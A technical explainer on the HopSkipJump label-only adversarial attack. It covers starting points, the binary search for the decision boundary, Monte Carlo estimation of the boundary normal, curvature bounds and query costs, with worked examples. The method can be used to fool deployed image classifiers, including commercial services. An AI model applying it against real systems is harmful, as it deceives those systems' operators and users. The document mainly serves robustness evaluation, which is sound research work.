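# The HopSkipJump attack and its Monte Carlo estimate of the boundary normal

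## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

HopSkipJump is an algorithm that looks for small changes to an input, usually an image, that make a classifier give it a different label. It submits inputs and uses only the predicted labels, without access to the classifier's inner workings or confidence scores. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020) presented it in *HopSkipJumpAttack* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. An attacker can use it to fool a deployed system, and an evaluator can use it to measure a classifier's robustness, which is lower when a smaller change is enough to alter the label.

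Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines it as a modified sample that stays similar to the original, for instance by some distance measure, but changes the model's prediction to what the attacker wants. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that might correctly classify an image as a tiger cat but, after slight changes to the pixel values, classify it as a bus. People often cannot see the difference between the two images.

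Ordinary testing tends to miss such failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. An attack searches for the failure deliberately, so it gives some information about the worst case rather than the average case that random trials measure.

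### What the attacker can see

A typical classifier computes a score for every class and returns the highest-scoring class as its label. Attackers differ in how much of this they can observe.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and trained parameters, and can use them to calculate a gradient, the direction in which changing the input makes a wrong class gain on the right one fastest. An attacker who sees only the scores can still estimate that direction by nudging the input and recording how much the scores change. If the classifier returns only a label, most nudges don't change the output. For example, if an image scores 0.70 for "cat" and a nudged copy scores 0.55, the classifier labels both "cat", and the attacker cannot tell that the nudge helped.

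Attacks that work under this last restriction are called label-only, hard-label, or decision-based attacks. The term "black-box" is broader and doesn't specify which outputs the attacker sees. NIST applies it to attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, and its definition of query access covers services that return either labels or confidences. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, treats these two cases separately. It also lists transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute classifier, attacks the substitute using gradients, and hopes that the real classifier makes the same mistakes.

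Label-only access is a realistic assumption. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, note that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often show outside users only the final decision. Brendel and colleagues tried a label-only attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. Clarifai supplied confidence scores, but the researchers did not use them in the attack. They found adversarial images for both models, but most needed much larger changes than images attacked on standard research networks, and some had slightly noticeable noise.

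### The problem in symbols

The original input, x*, is one that the classifier labels correctly, and d is the number of values in it. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 values, a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

The attacker's goal determines which inputs count as adversarial. In an untargeted attack, the classifier can give any wrong label. In a targeted attack, it must give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The choice between them depends on the application. For example, Carlini and colleagues observe that a defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

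The margin function S expresses either goal as a single number:

- Untargeted: S(x) = the highest score among the wrong classes, minus the score of the correct class.
- Targeted: S(x) = the score of the target class, minus the highest score among all other classes.

S is positive when the input x is adversarial and negative when it is not. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where S is zero because the two scores are equal. Suppose a classifier gives the original image 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for bus. For an untargeted attack, S is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50. If a change to the image moves the scores to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, S rises to +0.02 and the attack succeeds. For an attack that targets bus, the same altered image has S = 0.10 − 0.46 = −0.36, so the attack has not succeeded.

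A label-only attacker learns only the sign of S from each query. This sign is the indicator φ, which equals +1 if the input is adversarial and −1 if it is not. In the example, the attacker would see φ go from −1 to +1 without learning that the margin had moved by 0.52 or that the new image clears the boundary by only 0.02.

How small a change is can be measured by its L2 or L-infinity distance. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, the L-infinity distance is 0.01 and the L2 distance is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. If the attacker instead shifts only one value by 0.55, the L2 distance is the same but the L-infinity distance is 55 times as large. For the same shift per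 value, L2 distance also grows with the size of the image. A uniform shift of 0.01 has an L2 distance of 0.28 on MNIST and about 3.9 on ImageNet, so L2 distances from different datasets are not directly comparable.

The attacker's problem is then:

minimise the distance between x and x*, subject to φ(x) = +1.

The solution lies on the decision boundary, because the attacker could move slightly closer to x* from any point inside the adversarial region and still have an adversarial input. The search can therefore concentrate on the boundary.

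Carlini and colleagues give the mean or median of this minimum distance over many test images as one of the standard definitions of robustness. They add that computing such worst-case quantities exactly is usually intractable. An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance instead. If it finds an adversarial image at distance 0.5, the true minimum is 0.5 or less. It cannot rule out a closer one, so a weak attack, or one that stops too early, makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

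### Why an evaluator would work from labels alone

Even someone who tests their own model, and so has its gradients, may have reason to use an attack that ignores them, because gradients can be misleading. Some defences don't remove the adversarial examples but only make the gradient useless for finding them, which is called gradient masking. A gradient-based attack then fails, and the defence wrongly appears to work.

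Defensive distillation is the best-known case. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's outputs. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At test time the defender sets the temperature back to 1, which makes the scores entering that conversion T times larger. The probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, and the gradient of the training loss nearly vanishes. In early tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, as Brendel and colleagues recount. It recovered to almost 100% once attackers took gradients of the raw scores instead.

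Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which score is largest, so it leaves the labels and the decision boundary the same and does not affect a label-only attack. Brendel and colleagues checked this with their own label-only method on ordinary and distilled networks. They measured the squared L2 distance divided by the number of input values, and took the median over images. With distillation, this rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. They call the distances with and without distillation "fairly similar", which describes MNIST better than CIFAR-10, because the distances themselves (before squaring) increased by about 8% and 50%. Both distilled networks were still easy to fool with the label-only method, although the fast gradient sign method, a simple gradient-based attack, failed on both.

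A label-only attack can therefore serve as a check on a gradient-based one. Anyone who holds the whole model can also read its labels, so an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without. If the label-only attack finds closer adversarial examples, the gradient-based attack has fallen short, and gradient masking may be the cause. Carlini and colleagues stress that resistance to an attacker with full knowledge implies resistance to one with less, but not the reverse, so a failed label-only attack does not show that the model would resist a gradient-based one. They also warn against running existing attacks with default settings and taking failure as proof of robustness, which applies to HopSkipJump too.

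The same reasoning applies to models that have no gradient, such as a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees. A randomised defence that adds fresh noise to every prediction disrupts gradients, and it can also make the label of an input near the boundary change from one query to the next. A label-only attack can still run on such a model, but its measurements are less reliable.

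### Why queries are the cost that matters

This approach requires many queries. Each one yields only φ, which has two possible values and so carries at most one bit, while the attacker is searching for a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. As Xu and colleagues explain, a label typically changes only when an input moves across or near the boundary, so queries elsewhere mostly give the attacker no new information. A commercial service may charge for queries, cap them, or flag an account that sends thousands of near-identical images. An evaluator with a local copy of the model is limited by computing time instead.

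Brendel and colleagues compared label-only and gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, averaging over 20 images. DeepFool, a fast gradient-based attack, used about 7 forward passes through the network (predictions) and 37 backward passes (gradients) per image. Carlini and Wagner's slower gradient-based attack used 16,000 of each. The label-only attack by Brendel and colleagues used no backward passes and about 1,200,000 forward passes, so a test on 250 images would take 300 million predictions. That figure is for running the attack to full convergence. The changes to the image become too faint to see much earlier, but an evaluator who wants the minimum distance must continue past that point.

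### Boundary Attack and its successor

That method was Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work on deep networks and on images as large as ImageNet's. It starts with an input that is already adversarial, however different from x*, and moves it closer to x*, whereas most earlier methods started with the original image and altered it until the label changed. For an untargeted attack, the starting point is random noise, redrawn until the classifier gives it a wrong label. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the classifier puts in the target class.

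At each step of the walk, the algorithm draws a random direction, scales it to a small fraction of the current distance to x*, and adjusts the result so that the new point is exactly as far from x* as the old one. If the point is still adversarial after this sideways move, the algorithm adds a short move towards x* and queries again. It keeps the new point if it is adversarial after both moves. Otherwise it returns to the old point and draws another direction.

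The answers do affect later steps through the sizes of the moves. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways moves should stay adversarial. The algorithm shortens these moves if far fewer do, and lengthens them if about half or more do. It tunes the inward move in a similar way, and the attack has converged when that move shrinks to zero. But this tuning uses only the success rate. The direction of a rejected move does not affect the next draw, so the algorithm may use its next query to try nearly the same move. Brendel and colleagues suggested improving this by making each proposal depend on recent successes and failures.

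HopSkipJump queries the classifier at a batch of small random displacements from one point. A displacement that leaves the adversarial region is evidence about where the boundary lies, because if the boundary is roughly flat, the opposite displacement would probably have stayed inside. The attack therefore averages the displacements, counting each one positively when φ is +1 and negatively when φ is −1. The average approximates the boundary normal, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the adversarial region. The gradient of S at the boundary has the same direction, so the attack obtains from labels a usable substitute for the gradient, which label-only access does not provide.

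HopSkipJump was first called Boundary Attack++, which reflected its debt to the older Boundary Attack. A later version of the preprint introduced the present name, which many papers shorten to HSJA. Mahmood and Rathbun date the first release to 3 April 2019. Xu and colleagues describe two later attacks that build on it. QEBA uses fewer queries by restricting the search to a smaller space of directions, and SQBA combines HopSkipJump's estimate with gradients from a substitute model.

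In its basic L2 form, the attack starts from an adversarial input and runs a binary search along the straight line between that input and x* to find a point just on the adversarial side of the boundary. It sends the batch of probes around this point and averages them into an estimate of the normal direction. It then takes a step along that direction, starting with a length proportional to the current distance from x* and halving it until the new point is adversarial. This step usually leads away from x*, but the next binary search goes from the new point back towards x* and meets the boundary at a different place, normally one closer to x*. The attack sends a new and somewhat larger batch of probes there, and the cycle repeats until the query budget runs out.

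## Finding a starting image and searching for the decision boundary

A binary search for the decision boundary needs one image on each side of it. The original input x* is on the non-adversarial side, so each run begins by finding an adversarial image.

### Untargeted runs start from noise

For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues mixed x* with an image of random pixel values, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and raised the share of noise, w, until the classifier gave a wrong label. The mixture is (1 − w)·x* + w·noise, so its distance from x* is w times the distance of the pure noise from x*.

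Mixing helps because pure noise is far from the original image. For a pixel of value v, the expected squared difference from uniform noise is 1/12 + (v − 1/2)², which ranges from 1/12 for mid-grey to 1/3 for black or white. Over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, pure noise is therefore at an L2 distance of roughly 112 to 224. If the label changes at w = 0.1, the run starts at a distance of roughly 11 to 22.

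Implementations differ in how they search for the right share of noise. Foolbox, a Python package of attacks, scans upwards from x*, by default with up to 1,000 noise images and 1,000 blending steps. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack* (2019), part of a Huawei toolkit, draws up to about 1,000 pure noise images, stopping when the classifier mislabels one. It then halves the range of w until it is narrower than 0.001, which takes 10 queries. HEART (2024), an extension of the attack library ART, does the same but allows only 100 draws by default. With 1,000 steps, a scan that meets the boundary at w = 0.1 takes about 100 queries, so halving needs far fewer, although it can miss a closer crossing.

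### Targeted runs start from an image of the target class

Noise is a poor start for a targeted attack because the classifier would have to assign it to the target class. Chen and colleagues instead chose a target class at random from the incorrect labels and started from a random test image of that class. They used the same target and starting image for every attack in their comparison. Where their paper introduces the algorithm, it swaps the procedures for targeted and untargeted attacks, using noise for the targeted ones. Its description of the experiments matches the procedures given here, as does MindSpore's code.

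A run that starts from a real image usually begins much further from x* than one that starts from a noise mixture, and the choice of image can affect where the run ends. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted run may be "trapped in a bad local minimum" because its start is arbitrary. A local minimum is a boundary point that is closer to x* than the boundary points around it, but another part of the boundary may be closer.

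A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose x* is at (0, 0) and the target class occupies two separate discs of radius 1, centred at (4, 0) and (0, 2). The closest point to x* in the first disc is (3, 0), at distance 3, and the closest in the second is (0, 1), at distance 1. A run that starts in the first disc moves along its edge towards (3, 0). There the normal points directly away from x*, so the attack steps further into the disc along the line from x*, and the next binary search brings it back to (3, 0). Its probes are too short to reach the second disc, so their labels give no sign that it exists.

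Untargeted runs can get stuck in the same way, but any wrong class counts as a success, so an adversarial region is more likely to be nearby.

### How much the start matters

Chen and colleagues did not separately test how the starting image affects the result. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, their median L2 distance was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. Part of this gap arises because a targeted attack must reach one specific class rather than any wrong class. But they also cite an average distance of 0.96 for Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based targeted attack. If that figure holds for a comparable network, much closer targeted images exist than the ones HopSkipJump found. HopSkipJump may have been trapped, or it may only have needed more queries, since it had still not converged on ImageNet after 25,000.

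More direct evidence comes from a related attack, Boundary Attack. In *Copy and Paste*, Brunner, Diehl and Knoll (2019) ran a version of it on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, and counted queries until the L2 distance fell below 25.89. In one run they started from the closest available image of the target class. In another they used a second network to find the parts of target-class images that matter most for classification, then pasted those parts onto x*. They made 50 candidates per image this way, ranked them by distance, and kept the first one that the classifier put in the target class, usually within 10 tries.

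The new starts cut the median number of queries from 5,485 to 1,541. After 500 queries, 29% of runs had succeeded, compared with 4% with the old starts. The advantage was smaller after 15,000 queries, at 90% compared with 80%. For one image with the target "lion", the run from the pasted start went from distance 29.5 to 5.5 in 10,000 queries, while the run from the full-sized lion photograph went from 152.7 to 22.4.

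These numbers may not carry over to HopSkipJump, although a closer start should help both attacks because both start from an adversarial image and stay near the boundary. Brunner and colleagues set their attack to concentrate on pixels where the current image differs from x*, which suits a start that changes only a small patch, whereas HopSkipJump's probes change every pixel. The threshold was also loose enough that some pasted images met it before the attack began, and Brunner and colleagues argue that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial.

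An evaluator can run the attack from several starting images and keep the closest result, which is still an upper bound on the minimum distance. If the runs end at very different distances, at least some of them were trapped in a local minimum or unfinished. Similar distances are weaker evidence that the runs succeeded, since the runs may all have reached the same local minimum. If one start in five leads to the best region, ten independent starts all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but the evaluator doesn't know the real proportion.

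Several full runs also take several times as many queries or, under a fixed query budget, leave fewer for each run. That is a poor choice on ImageNet, where a single targeted run is unfinished after 25,000 queries. Running only the first binary search from each candidate, then continuing from the boundary point closest to the original image, takes fewer queries. At 10 queries per search, 20 candidates take 200. The closest point at this stage will not always lead to the best final result.

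### The binary search line by line

Let x̃ be the adversarial image from which the search begins. In the L2 version, the search looks along the straight line between x* and x̃, where each point is a mixture:

x(α) = (1 − α)·x* + α·x̃.

The mixing weight α is the share of the adversarial image, so α = 0 gives x* and α = 1 gives x̃. Every mixture of two valid images has pixel values between 0 and 1. The search, which Chen and colleagues give as Algorithm 1, runs as follows:

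1. Set the lower end of the interval to 0 and the upper end to 1.
2. If the interval is no wider than the search tolerance θ, go to step 5.
3. Query the classifier at the midpoint.
4. If φ = +1, move the upper end to the midpoint. If φ = −1, move the lower end there. Return to step 2.
5. Return the image at the upper end.

Suppose that x̃ is at distance 10 from x* and that the line crosses the boundary once, at α = 0.30. The first five queries give:

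| Query | Midpoint | φ | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +1 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | +1 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | −1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

If the search stopped here, it would return the image at α = 0.3125, which is 3.125 from x*, while the boundary is at distance 3.

The search returns the upper end, which is always adversarial because it starts that way and moves only to midpoints that the classifier labels as adversarial. The lower end would be slightly closer to x*, but the classifier still labels it correctly, so it would be useless as a final result. The next cycle also needs a point on the adversarial side. Returning the upper end leaves a small gap between the returned image and the crossing, at most θ times the distance between x̃ and x*.

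The paper is inconsistent about the mixing weight α. Equation (6) defines the mixture as α·x* + (1 − α)·x̃, which puts α on the original image, but Algorithm 1 only works if α is the weight on the adversarial image. An implementation that follows both literally searches in the wrong direction. In the example above, the first midpoint is adversarial, so the upper end moves down to 0.5, and under equation (6) smaller weights lead back towards x̃. Every later midpoint is also adversarial, and the search returns almost the image it started from. If the crossing is closer to x̃ than to x*, every midpoint is non-adversarial and the search returns x*. MindSpore's code and Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* both use Algorithm 1's convention, which applies from here on.

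The search also relies on the classifier giving the same label every time for the same image. If the labels vary randomly, the search can continue in the wrong half of the interval. *PopSkipJump* (2021) modifies the attack to address this problem. The L-infinity version of the search still halves the interval, but it limits the change to each pixel instead of mixing the two images.

### What the search costs

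Each query halves the interval, so after n queries its width is 2⁻ⁿ. For the L2 attack, Chen and colleagues set θ = d^(−3/2), a value meant to keep the error in the normal estimate from growing with the dimension. The search therefore needs 1.5 × log₂ d queries, rounded up. Holistic AI uses a coarser tolerance, 0.01/√d, and needs fewer:

| Dataset | d | θ = d^(−3/2) | Queries | θ = 0.01/√d | Queries |
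|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 18 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 26 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |

An ImageNet photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, but with the paper's tolerance, the search takes only 11 more queries. The first batch of probes has 100 queries and later batches are larger, so the search is a small part of each cycle's queries.

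An untargeted run in MindSpore starts with two searches. The first narrows the share of noise to within 0.001, which takes 10 queries. The second is the search in the table, with the resulting mixture as x̃. Its interval again runs from 0 to 1, so on MNIST the two searches take 25 queries in total.

### When the tolerance is finer than the arithmetic

On ImageNet, the paper's tolerance of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ is too fine for the numbers that most networks use. HEART holds its images in single precision, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than three times the tolerance.

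The 25th and 26th queries change α by 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and no pixel changes by more than that. A bright pixel therefore either stays the same or jumps by a whole gap between representable values. Rounding inside the network adds further error, so the labels depend on rounding as much as on the position of the boundary. These two queries waste a little of the query budget but do no other harm. Even with exact arithmetic, they would shorten a distance of 100 by less than 0.000005.

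An implementation that stored α itself in single precision could have a worse problem, a loop that never ends. When the two ends of the interval are neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1, there is no such number between them, so the interval stops shrinking while it is still wider than θ. MindSpore avoids this because NumPy, the numerical library it uses, keeps α in double precision.

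Saving the result as an ordinary image file is a bigger risk. Such files usually store each value in 256 levels, spaced 0.0039 apart, so rounding to the nearest level can move a value by almost 0.002. An ImageNet change with an L2 distance of 0.84, the untargeted median above, has a root mean square of only about 0.0022 per value. Rounding can undo much of that change, and the image was barely across the boundary before rounding. An evaluator who reports saved images should query the classifier again with the saved file.

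### Lines that cross the boundary more than once

The worked example had a single crossing, but a line through image space can leave the correct class, re-enter it and leave again. Suppose x̃ is again at distance 10 from x*, and the points on the line are adversarial for α between 0.18 and 0.30 and for α above 0.60. The nearest crossing is at 0.18, a distance of 1.8 from x*. The first query, at 0.5, returns −1, so the search discards everything below 0.5 and converges on 0.60. The image it returns is at distance 6, more than three times as far from x* as the nearest crossing.

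If the first adversarial stretch ran from 0.18 to 0.55 instead, the query at 0.5 would return +1, and the search would find the crossing at 0.18. The result depends on where the midpoints fall. Because the lower end of the interval is always non-adversarial and the upper end always adversarial, the interval must contain at least one crossing into the adversarial region, and the search will converge on one. The search does not reveal whether another crossing is closer to x*.

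A scan outwards from x* is better at finding the nearest crossing. Queries at α = 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 would find the first stretch on the fourth attempt, and a binary search between 0.15 and 0.20 could then locate its edge. A scan at this spacing can miss only stretches narrower than 0.05. Foolbox's starting scan is much finer, with 1,000 blending steps by default, but uses more queries.

If the search misses a closer crossing, the reported distance is still a valid upper bound, but it is larger than necessary. Later cycles search along other lines and may find the closer region. But they start from the part of the boundary that the first search found, so the whole run can miss a thin adversarial region nearer to x*.

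## Estimating the normal direction from random probes

The binary search leaves the attack at a point x that is adversarial but almost on the decision boundary. To get closer to the original image, the attack needs the normal direction at x, which it estimates from the labels of nearby points. Chen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Draw B random unit vectors u, with every direction equally likely. One way is to draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length.
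2. Query the classifier at the B probes x + δu, where δ is the probe radius.
3. Multiply each unit vector by its indicator φ. This reverses the vectors whose probes were not adversarial and leaves the others alone.
4. Average the results:

G = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu)·u.

The L2 attack then divides G by its length, because it uses only the direction. In practice it also subtracts a baseline, the mean indicator of the batch, from each indicator before averaging. Because x is slightly inside the adversarial region, +1 tends to be more common than −1, and the subtraction reduces the noise that this imbalance adds to the average. The plain average is easier to analyse, especially when x lies exactly on the boundary.

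### Six probes in two dimensions

Suppose the inputs have only two values, the boundary is the horizontal axis, and everything above it is adversarial. The point x is at the origin, so the true normal is (0, 1). Six probes might come out as follows:

| Angle of u | u | φ | φ·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | +1 | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 75° | (0.26, 0.97) | +1 | (0.26, 0.97) |
| 130° | (−0.64, 0.77) | +1 | (−0.64, 0.77) |
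| 200° | (−0.94, −0.34) | −1 | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 250° | (−0.34, −0.94) | −1 | (0.34, 0.94) |
| 320° | (0.77, −0.64) | −1 | (−0.77, 0.64) |

The average of the last column is (0.18, 0.67). It points 15° away from the true normal, so the alignment, which is the cosine of that angle, is 0.97.

After the reversals, all six vectors point to the adversarial side, so their vertical parts add up to 4.00. Their horizontal parts have mixed signs and largely cancel, leaving 1.07. The probes at 20° and 200° are exact opposites and contribute the same vector, so on a flat boundary the second query adds no new information.

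Six probes are enough here because a random direction in the plane usually has a large vertical component, which a random direction in thousands of dimensions almost never has.

### Why the average points along the normal

Let n be the true normal. Each probe direction is u = βn + w, where β is the cosine of the angle between u and n, and w is parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, φ is +1 when β is positive and −1 when β is negative, so φβ = |β|.

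Every direction βn + w has a mirror image, βn − w, which is equally likely. Both have the same β and so the same indicator, but their sideways parts are opposite. Averaged over all directions, the sideways parts cancel exactly, which leaves

E[φu] = E|β| · n,

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible draws.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, give a short proof of the exact value of E|β|. Let a be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and let u be a divided by its length ‖a‖. The part of a that lies along n is a single standard normal number, whose average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80. That size is also |β| times ‖a‖. The direction and length of a are independent, so E|β| is √(2/π) divided by the average length of a, which is very close to √d. With Γ for the gamma function,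 which extends factorials to fractions, the result is

E|β| = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πd)).

In two dimensions the exact value is 0.64, close to the 0.67 in the example. The approximation gives 0.56 there, but its error is only about 0.03% at d = 784. The approximate values are 0.028 for MNIST, 0.014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0021 for ImageNet. An average ImageNet probe moves towards or away from the boundary by about 0.2% of its length, and nearly all its movement is parallel to the boundary.

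### How accurate one batch is

The sideways parts cancel exactly only over infinitely many probes. For a flat boundary, we can derive how well a finite batch estimates the normal by comparing two lengths.

Along the normal, G has a length of about √(2/(πd)), the mean just found. Sideways, each probe contributes φw, which averages to zero and has an expected squared length of 1 − 1/d, or practically 1. Averaging B independent vectors of this kind divides the expected squared length by B, so the sideways error in G has a length of about 1/√B. The two parts are perpendicular, which gives

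alignment ≈ √(2/(πd)) / √(2/(πd) + 1/B) = 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

For a first batch of 100 probes on CIFAR-10, the estimate's component along the true normal is 0.014 long, and its sideways error is 0.1, about seven times as long. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is 0.14, so the estimate is 82° off.

Solving the formula for B gives (πd/2) · c²/(1 − c²) as the number of probes needed to reach an alignment c. The table also includes batches of 700 probes because the batch size grows with the cycle number t as 100√t, and a run of 25,000 queries ends with batches of about that size.

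| Dataset | Alignment, B = 100 | Alignment, B = 700 | Probes for 0.5 | Probes for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.60 | 410 | 5,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1,600 | 21,000 |
| ImageNet | 0.02 | 0.05 | 79,000 | 1,000,000 |

A single ImageNet estimate with an alignment of 0.5 would take more than three times the 25,000 queries that Chen and colleagues allowed for a whole run. HopSkipJump instead makes many poor estimates, and the step size determines how much progress the attack makes with each one. Even an alignment of 0.02 is about ten times the average for a single random direction, and the estimate is almost certain to point to the adversarial side. While the alignment is small, it grows with the square root of the batch size, so doubling it takes four times as many probes.

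These figures are close to the upper limit for the plain average. Since φβ can never exceed |β|, a flat boundary gives the longest possible mean along the normal. Curvature, or a point slightly off the boundary, can only shorten it.

*PopSkipJump* gives nearly the same formula but draws its probes from a normal distribution instead of a sphere, which makes little difference in high dimensions. For noise-free labels at the boundary, its approximation is the one above with d − 1 in place of d. It also covers classifiers that sometimes return the wrong label. If each label flips with probability ε, the mean along the normal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the number of probes needed for the same alignment rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². This means 23% more probes if 5% of labels are wrong and 56% more if 10% are. Wrong labels therefore affect the averaging much less than the binary search.

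### Theorem 2: how far curvature can turn the estimate

The boundary of a real network is curved, so some probes get a different label from the one a flat boundary would give. Theorem 2 of the HopSkipJump paper limits the damage. It assumes that x lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of the margin function S changes at a limited rate near x: between any two nearby points, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them. Then

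cos∠(E[G], ∇S(x)) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²),

where ∇S(x) is the gradient of S at x and ‖∇S(x)‖ is its length.

The bound is easier to interpret when written as 1 − (9/8)(δd/R)², where R = ‖∇S(x)‖/L is a distance. Near x, the boundary bends no more sharply than a sphere with a radius of about R. On CIFAR-10 with R = 10, the bound guarantees an alignment of at least 0.999 for the expected estimate at a probe radius of 0.0001, and at least 0.89 at a radius of 0.001. At 0.01, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing useful.

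The proof divides the sphere of probe directions into two caps and a band between them:

1. Approximate S near x. Because S(x) = 0, Taylor's theorem gives S(x + δu) = δ∇S(x)·u plus a remainder of at most Lδ²/2 in size.
2. Find the probes whose labels are certain. Let h = Lδ/(2‖∇S(x)‖), and let β again be the cosine between u and the normal. If β > h, the main term outweighs the remainder and the probe is adversarial. If β < −h, the probe is not adversarial. These two sets of directions are caps around n and −n. Between them is a thin band around the equator, where curvature may decide the label. Let p be the probability that a probe falls in the band.
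3. Compare E[φu] with its value for a flat boundary, which is m·n with m = E|β|. In the caps the labels are the same as for a flat boundary. In the band a label may be reversed, which changes φu by a vector of length 2. The two expected values therefore differ by at most 2p.
4. Turn this distance into an angle. A vector within 2p of another vector of length m makes an angle with it whose sine is at most 2p/m, provided that 2p is less than m. The cosine is then at least √(1 − 4(p/m)²). This is at least 1 − (9/2)(p/m)² whenever the latter is positive, which is the only case in which the bound is useful.
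5. Bound the ratio p/m. The probability density of β is highest at zero, where it equals 1/b for a constant b that depends only on d. The band has width 2h, so p ≤ 2h/b. Integrating |β| against the same density gives m = 2/((d − 1)b). The constant cancels, and p/m ≤ (d − 1)h.
6. Substitute h. The loss of alignment is at most 9L²δ²(d − 1)²/(8‖∇S(x)‖²), and replacing d − 1 with d gives the theorem.

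In step 3 of their proof, Chen and colleagues allow a difference of 3p. The next step follows from 2p but not from 3p. The final bound is the same, so the theorem still holds.

The bound depends on the dimension d in two ways. On a high-dimensional sphere most directions lie close to the equator, so the share p of probes that fall in a band of fixed width around it grows in proportion to √d. The mean along the normal, m, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so an error of the same size changes its direction more. The ratio p/m is therefore proportional to d, which is why Chen and colleagues make the probe radius proportional to 1/d.

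### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 2 concerns the direction of the expected estimate, which is what infinitely many probes would give, and does not limit the noise in a finite batch. For a flat boundary, L is zero and the bound equals 1 for any batch size, yet a batch of 100 probes on CIFAR-10 has an alignment of 0.14. Chen and colleagues name three sources of error in their estimate, and the theorem covers only curvature within the probe radius. The other two are the distance of x from the boundary and variance.

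The HopSkipJump paper also describes the estimate as "asymptotically unbiased". In statistics this usually refers to a growing sample, but here it refers to a shrinking probe radius. As δ approaches zero, the direction of the expected estimate approaches the true normal. Shrinking the radius reduces any error from curvature but not the noise, and adding probes at a fixed radius reduces only the noise. "Unbiased" applies only to the direction, since the expected estimate E[G] on a flat boundary has length √(2/(πd)) however steep S is.

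The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the adversarial region on CIFAR-10 is a ball of radius 10, x is on its surface, and the probe radius is 0.1. A probe lands inside the ball only if β is above 0.1/(2 × 10) = 0.005, so about 39% of probes are adversarial instead of half. But the ball curves equally in every sideways direction, so the mirror-image argument still holds. The expected estimate therefore points exactly along the normal, and is only about 4% shorter than for a flat boundary. Theorem 2 gives a lower bound below −1,000 for the same case, so a negative bound does not mean the estimate is bad.

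### How much the scores would help

Mathematicians call it zeroth-order optimisation when they minimise a function using only its values, without its gradient. As Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, explain, recent methods in this field recover the gradient from finite differences:

(S(x + δu) − S(x))/δ ≈ u·∇S(x).

An attacker who sees the classifier's scores can compute the left-hand side. The attacker then learns from each probe how steeply S rises or falls in the direction u, whereas a label gives only the sign of the change. The simplest way to use this extra information is to weight each u by its finite difference instead of by ±1, so that probes nearly perpendicular to the boundary count for more than probes nearly parallel to it.

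For a flat boundary with the slope scaled to 1, each probe contributes βu to the score-based estimate. Its mean along the normal is E[β²] = 1/d, and its sideways part has an expected squared length of about 1/d. With B probes, the alignment is therefore about 1/√(1 + d/B). The label-only version has πd/2 in place of d, so reducing each score to a single bit requires only π/2 times as many probes, or 57% more, to reach the same alignment.

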